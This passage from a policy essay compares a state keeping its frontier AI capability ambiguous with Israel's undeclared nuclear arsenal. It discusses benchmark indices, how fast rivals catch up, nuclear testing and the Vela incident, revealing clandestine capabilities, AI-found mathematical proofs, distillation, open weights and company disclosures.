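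*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, divides these dangers between two enemies, one that would attack the country if it were weak and another that would strike first if it were becoming strong. Ambiguity can then be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish the enemies are and how accurate their intelligence is. A state with frontier AI could easily be in this position, with one rival looking for weakness and another afraid of being left behind.

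In a 1985 paper about company managers who may or may not have news to report, the economist Ronald Dye identified another reason silence can last. Suppose that a quarter of the actors on the scale have no proof to offer, whatever their strength. Actors below 33 who do have proof can then stay silent and hide among them. Half of the silent group have no proof and average 50, while the other half are withholding it and average about 17. Observers therefore estimate a silent actor's strength at about 33, so nobody below that level gains by speaking.

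AI developers have many innocent reasons for silence. A model may be unfinished or untested, or a ministry may classify everything it does. The US Navy deliberately created innocent silence by giving the same non-answer about every ship, and a government could do the same by refusing from the outset to discuss any of its models. Dye's argument on its own explains how such silence protects weak actors, since a strong actor that profits from its reputation will still disclose its strength. Innocent silence helps strong actors only when they have a reason to hide, such as a threat of sabotage, because they are harder to pick out when more actors are silent.

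A strong actor can also demonstrate less capability than it has. A test result sets only a lower bound on what an AI model can do, and the developer chooses which model to test and how much computing power to give it. Suppose actors' capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. While strength is always an advantage, an actor at 90 has no reason to demonstrate only 60, and observers will assume that anyone who does can do no more. But once rivals threaten any actor above 80, the actor at 90 would prefer to be taken for a 60. The actors above 80 would have to vary the levels they demonstrated, because if they all showed 79, that score would look suspicious. If they spread their results evenly between 20 and 80, three in four of all demonstrations in that range would still reflect the actor's full capability.

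Israel could not have shown the world a small, crude bomb to hide better ones, because even a crude bomb would have revealed that it had nuclear weapons. A state can show a good AI model and keep quiet about a better one, and its openness about the first makes its silence about the second less noticeable. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company sells its Claude Fable 5.2 model to anyone and keeps a twin called Mythos, which lacks the public model's safeguards, for vetted groups. Tests of Fable show the minimum that Mythos can do. Anthropic announces both models, but a government using the same arrangement would not have to.

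### Measuring AI progress

AI capability has no natural scale from 0 to 100. The nearest substitute is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. A single benchmark soon becomes useless for comparing the best models, because they all get nearly everything right. Two models may also never have been tested on the same benchmark.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the index. They assume that each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and that the model's score on the benchmark is

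score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. With α at 1, a model one unit better scores 73 per cent, and one two units better 88 per cent. A computer then finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores, which in the paper meant 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

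According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI capability, Epoch sets its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. These values are a convention, so a score of 160 has meaning only in comparison with other models' scores. Ho and colleagues found, however, that their measure tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by how long a person would need for them. A year of progress at the rate of late 2025 corresponded to tasks about 7.6 times as long.

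In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on the index has since risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch puts the rate for models without this ability at 6 points a year. The record is now 174, according to Globaia, whose charts use Epoch's data. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the index.

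Capability measurements are rough even for models that anyone can test. Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June, but each score has a 90 per cent range about six points wide, so either model could be the better one. Estimates of the same model also shift. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166.

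A single number also hides how uneven the models are. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't really capture a model's abilities, and that they used one for simplicity. When Epoch calculated separate indices for different subjects, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but only 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested new models on 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

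Benchmarks are a poor guide to practical work too. Their designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 per cent of the marks on average. Hong (2026) reports a later round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

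A foreign intelligence service judging a hidden model would face all of these problems and could not test the model itself. It might learn that a state's best system was "about ten points ahead" without knowing whether that meant better mathematics or better cyberattacks. This vagueness could suit a state that wanted to be feared in a general way, but it could also lead a nervous rival to assume the worst.

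### How quickly a lead loses its value

A warhead keeps its value for decades, but Epoch's scores show rivals catching up with a leading AI model within months. For each of four record-setting models, the table lists the first model from another developer, and the first from a Chinese developer, to score at least as high.

| Record model | Score | Released | First match from another developer | First Chinese match |
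|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, after 3 months | GLM-5.1, after 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.1 | November 2025 | GPT-5.2, after less than 1 month | Qwen3.7-Max, after 6 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 155.1 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7, after 4 months | Kimi K3, after 7 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 156.2 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, after under 4 months | Kimi K3, after 5 months |

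These dates are uncertain by some weeks or months, but other measures are consistent with them. Globaia counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one laboratory to another. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity the best model with published weights now scores about as well as the top private models did six or seven months earlier. Anyone can download such a model, so if a state hid a hacking model in the spring, every other state might have an equally good one by winter.

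At 14 points a year, public models would overtake a hidden model with a ten-point lead in less than nine months. To stay ahead, the state would have to keep training better models in secret. It would have to hide a continuing effort and the chips and people involved, whereas Israel has had to hide a finished object. These scores cover only released models, so a hidden project could be improving faster.

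A state may use its lead to gain advantages that outlast it. A weapon that a hidden model designed still works after other models have caught up, and so does an intelligence source that the model helped to recruit. The state's lasting secret is then the weapon or the source, which it could protect by ordinary means.

### Whether AI has lines of its own

This contrast between bombs and AI may seem too simple. Nuclear arsenals vary widely in size, range and explosive power, and the United States and the Soviet Union spent decades counting each other's missiles. AI may also have thresholds that matter as much as the first bomb did.

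Arsenals do vary in size and quality, but this does little to weaken the distinction. These differences matter most between two nuclear powers, when one might hope to destroy the other's weapons before they can be used. Against a neighbour without the bomb, the first few weapons provide most of the deterrence. A larger arsenal raises the attacker's possible loss, but that makes no difference to an attacker who already thinks the other state probably has a weapon.

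AI researchers and strategists have proposed several possible thresholds for AI capability. Perhaps the most discussed is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches human experts across most intellectual work. If AGI were a clear threshold, experts would agree on whether current models have crossed it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is only "almost" there because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

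Automated AI research would matter more to rivals, because a model that could improve its successors without human help might turn a small lead into a large one. But developers are approaching that point gradually. According to Anthropic figures summarised by the newsletter writer heeki, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its software in May 2026, and its engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude was still weak at choosing which problems to work on, though the gap was narrowing. A rival could not tell from any particular percentage that a developer had fully automated its research.

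The ability to carry out cyberattacks also comes in degrees. A model may be able to break into a badly maintained office network but not a military one, and the skill an attack requires rises as defenders use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

Code-breaking is the best candidate for a capability that a state either has or lacks. In practice, a state either can or can't read messages protected by a particular cipher, and it could prove the ability by decrypting one. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), lists threats to encryption among the scientific advances that could upset deterrence. It also describes how Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography, now a standard way of protecting messages, and kept it private for years before outside researchers described it. Technical secrets of this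 kind can therefore last. Yet code-breaking suits secrecy much better than opacity. A hidden bomb is useful because a state's enemies believe it exists, but if they suspect that the state can read their messages, they will change their cipher and make the capability worthless.

Pruet and colleagues also give a better argument for thresholds, which is that smooth progress in a model can have abrupt effects. In planning, for example, some military moves are traps that look attractive for several steps and turn out badly only later. A side whose AI looks one step further ahead than its opponent's can set traps that the opponent cannot see, so a slight improvement could suddenly matter a great deal. In their account, a state that is behind has little reason to attack the leader if more resources bring gradual gains. If more resources bring sudden jumps, the state may prefer to strike before the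 leader's advantage becomes decisive. Between these cases they place "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity.

Such thresholds may well exist, but they would be a poor basis for opacity. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but nobody knows at what score an AI's planning becomes decisive, and that score presumably depends on the opponent. The state might cross the threshold without noticing, and a frightened rival might wrongly believe it had.

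*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on how dangerous this is. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long "pre-AGI zone", in which states can't tell what their rivals can do and have no missiles to count. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between Washington and Moscow, and she would prefer faster progress if rivals could observe it. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety. James Fearon doubts that any level of AI would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, since nobody could test such an attack in advance. If he is right, no state will reach the most frightening AI threshold, at least against a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller points out that a government might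 attack anyway if it believed its rival was about to reach that threshold.

Kreps fears a different kind of ambiguity from the one that Baliga and Sjöström found could make war and weapons programmes less likely. An opportunist who is unsure whether a small state has a bomb can leave that state alone and be no worse off next year. But a government that is unsure how far ahead a rival's AI is, and how fast it is improving, may expect its position to weaken the longer it waits.

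## What a nuclear test showed, and how AI capability is shown

The plainest evidence of a nuclear weapon has been a test explosion, which both Rabin and Warnke counted as "introducing" the bomb. AI developers test their models all the time without outsiders noticing, so these tests don't show a rival government how far ahead their AI is.

### What a nuclear test does

Engineers test a bomb to learn whether their design works, though they can do without a test if the design is simple enough. The gun-type design was so simple that the United States dropped one on Hiroshima without having tested it, and South Africa could trust its six devices for the same reason. Plutonium doesn't suit a gun-type bomb, because its chain reaction starts too early and blows the bomb apart. Engineers instead surround a plutonium core with explosives that crush it evenly. The Americans were unsure enough of this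 method to test it in New Mexico in July 1945, a few weeks before they used it on Nagasaki. Israel made its plutonium at Dimona, so its bombs presumably work this way too. Its engineers could test the explosives around a harmless core, but without a full-yield test they have had to accept some doubt about the rest.

A test also alerts other governments. Distant seismometers record underground explosions, and analysts can usually distinguish them from earthquakes. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris and gives off two flashes of light, because its shock wave dims the fireball for a fraction of a second. The United States built its Vela satellites to detect this double flash.

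Finally, a test publicly signals that a state has joined the nuclear powers, and the NPT defines a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it has exploded a nuclear device. A government can still leave its status ambiguous after a test. India exploded a device in 1974 but called the explosion peaceful, and it declared itself a nuclear-weapon state only after its 1998 tests.

### The flash of September 1979

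Before dawn on 22 September 1979, a Vela satellite recorded a double flash far off the coast of South Africa. Vela satellites had detected 41 double flashes before, all from known nuclear tests, according to *Double Flash* (Krzyzaniak, 2019). President Jimmy Carter noted the signs of an explosion in his diary that night. *Carter administration covered up clandestine Israeli nuclear test* (Ynetnews, 2019) summarises the explanations he listed as "either South Africa, Israel or nothing".

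An Israeli test would have been very awkward for Carter. It would have broken the promise that Meir apparently made to Nixon and the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which Israel had joined. A 1977 American law cut off aid to countries that newly exploded a nuclear device. If the US government had officially concluded that Israel was responsible, it could no longer have avoided the subject.

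American experts disagreed about what the satellite had detected. At first the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that it was a small nuclear explosion, according to doc.surf's *Vela incident*, although nobody had found radioactive debris. In October a panel of scientists working for the CIA also judged that it was probably a test, according to Burr and Cohen's *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (2016). A larger White House panel then called a test unlikely. More evidence emerged in 1980, and a senior intelligence official dismissed the White House study as a "whitewash" shaped by "political considerations", according to an announcement reprinted by the History News Network. Studies released by the National Security Archive (2006) show that many other officials and government scientists also disagreed with the White House study.

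If the flash was a test, the US government still had to work out whose it was. The signal could have come from anywhere in an area about 3,000 miles across. In December 1979 the intelligence agencies wrote a memorandum that assumed, at the National Security Council's request, that a nuclear explosion had taken place. Its summary (US Director of Central Intelligence, 1979) lists as possibilities a secret test by South Africa, Israel, India or Pakistan, a joint test by South Africa and Israel, a Soviet test, and an accident. South Africa denies ever having tested a device.

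The evidence now favours the view that the Vela incident was a nuclear test, most likely an Israeli one with South African help. Later work on underwater sound recordings and radioactive traces supports a nuclear explosion, according to Wikipedia's *Vela incident*. Weiss (2015), in *Flash from the past*, finds the scientific and circumstantial case compelling, but notes that the government still keeps many relevant documents classified. Nobody has published direct proof of Israel's involvement, and no government has confirmed it.

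Israel could stay silent because the signal was ambiguous and Washington had good reason to leave it that way. Whether politics changed the White House panel's conclusion is still disputed. Yet even this ambiguous flash, which lasted less than a second, kept several American agencies arguing for months, and historians still argue about it. A clear signal, such as debris that laboratories could trace to an Israeli design, would have been much harder to ignore.

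### A restraint that others could check

Because a nuclear test is so hard to hide, other governments could see whether Israel was refraining from one, which gave Israel something to offer the United States in 1969. Rabin had refused Warnke's inspections, and Israel misled the visitors it did admit to Dimona, but the United States could watch for a test with seismometers and satellites, without Israel's cooperation. Although this monitoring was imperfect, as the Vela flash shows, it was good enough for an American president to say that he knew of no Israeli test. Arab governments were also under less pressure to respond to a bomb that nobody had seen explode.

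By not testing, Israel also gave up some confidence in its designs, and each year without a test was further evidence that it was keeping to the agreement.

A state with a secret AI model would struggle to offer anything similar. It could promise not to evaluate the model, but nobody could check. An evaluation consists of giving the model questions and scoring its answers. The model runs on the same chips in the same way as in ordinary use, and there is no tremor or flash for outsiders to detect. A promise not to test would also amount to a promise not to train, because much of a modern model's post-training consists of setting problems and rewarding correct answers. Such a promise would be dangerous as well, since a developer that never looked for hazardous skills in a model would not know whether the model had them.

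Even a historic achievement can take very little computing. Anthropic says its model found a major result in computer science, discussed below, while writing 14 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. One copy of the model writing 100 tokens a second, an assumed but plausible speed, would finish in about 39 hours. A satellite could not distinguish that computation from the other work in a data centre.

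A state could instead promise not to publish its results or release its best model. Outsiders could check this promise but would gain little from it, because the state could keep testing and improving the model in private at full speed, and they couldn't tell from its silence whether the model was remarkable or mediocre. While Israel refrained from testing, its neighbours had no nearby nuclear explosion to react to, but a silent state's rivals could still react to the new records that AI companies keep publishing.

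An inspector inside the laboratory could verify more, and some developers already let outside evaluators test unreleased models. But a state that lets inspectors measure its best model largely gives up ambiguity about what the model can do, whereas Israel could prove its restraint without admitting inspectors.

### When to show a secret weapon

If a state's AI gives off no signal, its rivals have to judge it from what the state chooses to show and what leaks out. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have studied how states choose what to show of their "clandestine capabilities", which the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* defines as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) opens with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet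 Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks. The machine deters nobody because the Soviets haven't yet told anyone about it.

Revealing a weapon also has a drawback, because an enemy who knows about it can adapt. Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states should conceal such capabilities, but they were thinking mainly of crises and wars, when losing a military advantage could be disastrous. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that in a long peacetime competition, a state that reveals some of its strength can discourage rivals and reassure allies, and that this may be worth some loss of effectiveness in a war that may never come.

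In their account, a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could achieve the same effect another way once the enemy neutralises the first, or if the enemy may be unable to respond. A state should therefore be most reluctant to reveal a unique capability that is easy to counter.

Green and Long draw their evidence from the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. The submarines first had to sail close to the United States because their missiles had short ranges. Later missiles could reach American cities from much farther away, and the submarines withdrew to protected waters near home, partly because Western tracking had improved. American officials had to keep reconsidering how much of their tracking ability to reveal. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, thinks Green and Long use "capability" too loosely, as another word for equipment. A navy can reveal that it can sink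 ships at long range without revealing how its missile finds them. Holmes also warns that forces can't practise realistically with a weapon they must keep hidden, so it may fail when they need it.

*Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a published exchange with two critics of the article, discusses a further risk, that technology will spread. A rival who learns that something is possible may build it too. This risk seems larger for AI than for submarine tracking, because AI developers use similar hardware and publicly known methods.

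### A software flaw and the model that finds it

Suppose a state's AI model has found one software vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker break into a system, in a rival's air defences. If the state describes the flaw to prove that it could switch off the radars, the rival will fix the software. If it switches off a radar as a demonstration, the rival's engineers will study what happened and probably find the flaw themselves. If it only hints, the rival may not believe it. Because the flaw is unique and easy to counter, the theory clearly implies that the state should keep it secret, which means it will not deter anyone.

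The model that found the flaw is easier to reveal. Anthropic's Claude, for example, has found errors in several major cryptographic libraries, collections of code that other programs use to encrypt data. A state whose model finds flaws regularly can give some away because the model will probably find more. With 40 flaws in a rival's systems, it could publish one and keep 39. The rival would fix that one and look for others like it. If the rival found 5 per cent of the rest, the state would still have about 37, and a model that discovered five a month would replace the loss in under three weeks. If the rival found half of the rest, the state would have about 20 left and need four months to recover.

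This could make the state's ability credible while its particular weapons stayed secret. But a rival that had just learned how good AI was at finding flaws would use its own AI to find and fix them, which might leave few to exploit. Publishing one flaw also doesn't show how many others the state has kept secret.

Cryptography partly solves this problem. The state can write a description of the flaw and publish only its hash, a short digital fingerprint from which nobody can recover the text. After someone fixes the flaw, the state can release the description, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match proves that the state knew about the flaw when it published the hash. But by then the flaw has lost its value, and the state's lead in AI may be gone too.

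### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic showed what unreleased models could do by publishing a result the models had produced. It concerned a problem called 3-SAT, which *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, explains using a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three has to be in its named position. The problem is to determine whether the switches can be set so that every rule is satisfied.

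Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists knew of shortcuts, but the work still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that it always would. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that, for some constant *c* above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT with *n* switches takes at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. Researchers then used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

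On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from smaller terms, it is 2 to the power of a constant times *n* × *f*(*n*), where

*f*(*n*) = log log *n* / √(log *n*)

As *n* grows, *f*(*n*) falls towards zero and eventually drops below any fixed *c*, so the hypothesis is false. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced its own refutation the same day. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. So for ten days only Anthropic had reason to know about it.

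Neither company had to release its model, let outsiders use it or explain how it was trained. Both supplied a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step, so a sceptic could verify the result without trusting either company. OpenAI also asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead an outside check of its proof before publication, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi to help. According to 许, the company neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements, and Impagliazzo found the proof's first version completely unreadable. Two other researchers had posted simpler proofs by the time Fortnow wrote on 28 October. The method had spread by then, as Green and Long's critics might have expected, but the models that found it stayed private.

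Other results in 2026 showed AI capability in the same way. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI credited a proof about the equations of fluid flow to an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". A foreign government could learn from OpenAI's own statement that the company's release gap was large, at least in mathematics.

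### What the mathematics leaves open

A correct proof doesn't show who found it, so outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that a model found it alone. The fluid-flow result set off a dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and a rival would have similar doubts about any single result. A large number of results makes the companies' accounts easier to believe. *Open No More* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one night, solving 372 major open problems, more than any hidden team of human mathematicians could plausibly have written.

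Published successes reveal little about how often a model fails. OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it received, so if the 372 were all it solved, it had tried more than 3,700. Anthropic reports that an unreleased Claude model improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, which was then a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The model first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and succeeded only after about 60 copies had worked together for a day and a half. Frequent failure would matter more in a military attack than in mathematics, where someone can discard thousands of failed attempts and publish the one that worked.

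The refutation also has no direct military use. With logarithms to base 2, *f*(*n*) is 1 when *n* is 65,536 and still one half when *n* has 78 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, far more than any computer could store. It therefore breaks no cipher. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm will never beat the programs engineers already use for such problems.

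The result is stronger evidence of some military capabilities than of others. Looking for a flaw in software or a weakness in a cipher resembles looking for a proof, since a computer can check each attempt and the searcher can keep trying. A rival that saw the October results would be wise to suspect that the same models were good at both. A proof in complexity theory is weak evidence that a model can plan a military campaign, because the planner has incomplete information and an enemy who reacts, and usually nobody can say whether the plan was right until people have acted on it.

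A government that wanted ambiguity could find this limited evidence attractive. It could let a national laboratory publish remarkable mathematics but refuse to discuss anything military, and other governments would have to draw their own conclusions. But a published result shows only the minimum the laboratory's AI can do, and it soon goes out of date. The government would have to keep publishing to maintain its reputation, and rivals would learn more about its progress from each new result.

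### Belief without a test

Israel never needed to demonstrate its bomb, because the CIA and later almost everyone else came to believe in it without a confirmed test. This may seem to imply that tests matter little, and that a state with frontier AI could also convince others through indirect evidence.

The objection is right about belief. Outsiders could infer Israel's bomb from its reactor, plutonium and missiles, because the physics was well known and other countries had already built working weapons from the same materials. They also needed only a rough answer. Rivals can similarly infer from a country's chips and researchers that its best hidden AI model is strong, and they will probably be right. They will find it much harder to work out how strong the model is, or at which tasks, because two developers with the same number of chips can produce models of quite different ability.

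By not testing, Israel allowed governments that already believed it had the bomb to keep treating the bomb as unannounced, and those governments could check that no test had taken place. A state with frontier AI might also be believed without a demonstration, as Israel was. But it would have no comparable act to refrain from, so it could not give willing governments a similar way to overlook its capability.

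## What products, papers and company filings reveal

A nuclear weapons programme sells nothing. The Israeli government pays for Dimona, so no customer or shareholder needs to see what it produces. Companies that build frontier AI have to recover their costs from customers and investors, who want to know what they are paying for. These companies therefore regularly publish evidence about their models, and foreign governments can read it too.

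### Testing and copying a public model

Once a company releases a model, anyone with an account can test it. Epoch's scores from November 2026, which put Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of its index, are as useful to the Chinese government as to American customers. A foreign intelligence service can also open accounts under false names and privately test, for example, whether the model finds flaws in the software its country's army uses.

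Rivals can copy some of a public model's abilities too, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer writes a large set of questions, sends them to a competitor's model, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce the good ones. This is ordinary post-training, except that the competitor's model supplies the examples. It can be cheap. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $50,000. The copy is usually less capable than the original, especially on tasks the questions didn't cover.

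American companies forbid competitors from distilling their models and try to block the accounts involved. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China then reported on a seven-month joint investigation. They cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, and they conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on this practice.

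A rival can't distil a model it can't query. A government that worries about copying therefore has a reason to keep its best model off the market, whether or not it also wants to be ambiguous about the model.

### Publishing the weights

Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models, which reveals much more than selling access does. A tester who has the weights can run the model in private, retrain it, remove its refusals and give it as much computing power as the test needs. The result is still only a lower bound on what the model can do, but it is probably closer to the model's real limit than a result obtained through a company's servers.

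The US government studies Chinese models this way. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has nevertheless assessed Zhipu's newest model and found it the most capable at cyberattacks of any model with published weights. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the model could build complete software exploits on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

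The comparison with Mythos also casts some doubt on how much distillation explains. Few outsiders could query Mythos Preview, so Zhipu's engineers are unlikely to have matched it mainly by copying its answers, though they may have learned a lot from other American models.

Publishing model weights is a deliberate Chinese strategy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described a plan to make foreign users dependent through cheap exports. Published weights also appeal to foreign companies that would not send their data to a server in China. The House investigators took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the Cursor programming tool) on the use of Chinese models.

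A government that follows this strategy gives up control over what others learn. Developers can't recall published weights, and anyone can remove a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In late September and early October an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Other governments also learn from incidents like this what Chinese models can do.

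### OpenAI's pretraining record

Leading American companies rarely publish the measurements that guide their own research. OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), a record of how well its models had performed after pretraining. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety standards more urgent.

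The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece of text that came next, its loss on that piece is −log *p*. The published figure is the average over a large sample, and a lower figure is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37 to 47 per cent across these models.

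METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, used OpenAI's data, which included an internal model, to estimate the company's pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

A foreign analyst could also use the published figures to estimate roughly when OpenAI will make its next large advance. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.70 to 0.68. If loss keeps falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, it will go from 0.76 to 0.70 in a little under five months and reach 0.68 in about six.

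They also give clues to how OpenAI made the last one. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the anonymous forum user gw combined the chart with public remarks by OpenAI staff and outside estimates of training times. gw guesses that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and finished another large run five or six months later. An intelligence service could start from the same evidence and add its own.

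Loss is an incomplete guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in ability. OpenAI also measured loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't calculate a comparable figure for another company's model.

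Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI published its own. He said he wanted to help the industry agree on shared limits to the pace of development. But the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, had already thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. As Grossman and Milgrom's argument predicts, a developer finds it harder to stay silent once another has disclosed.

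### What companies have to disclose

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business to investors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. US law makes companies liable for misleading statements in these filings, so a foreign government has more reason to believe one than a press release.

The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, picks out several facts that a rival would want. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. It planned to "close the loop", meaning to use its models to build better ones, and expected to lose to its competitors if it failed. According to the filing, its seven co-founders will control the company through a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent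 of the votes on most shareholder matters. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company warned investors that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity".

Israel still hides the size of its arsenal, whereas Anthropic has published its spending plans and strategy but keeps its training methods private. Rivals can therefore estimate the scale of Anthropic's programme fairly well, but they can't tell from its accounts how good its best model is.

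Governments have also begun to require safety disclosures. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and to notify the European Commission when the computation used to train a model passes a set threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

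Companies and governments can still keep much secret. California lets companies withhold trade secrets and material that bears on national security, and it keeps the summaries about internal use out of the public record. The EU exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A state that ran its best models inside a defence ministry would have to disclose little under these laws.

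Even a willing company may publish less than it knows. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in a public report on its models' risks that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR had access to the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but a rival who relied on it would have underestimated how close Anthropic thought it was to a factor of 2.

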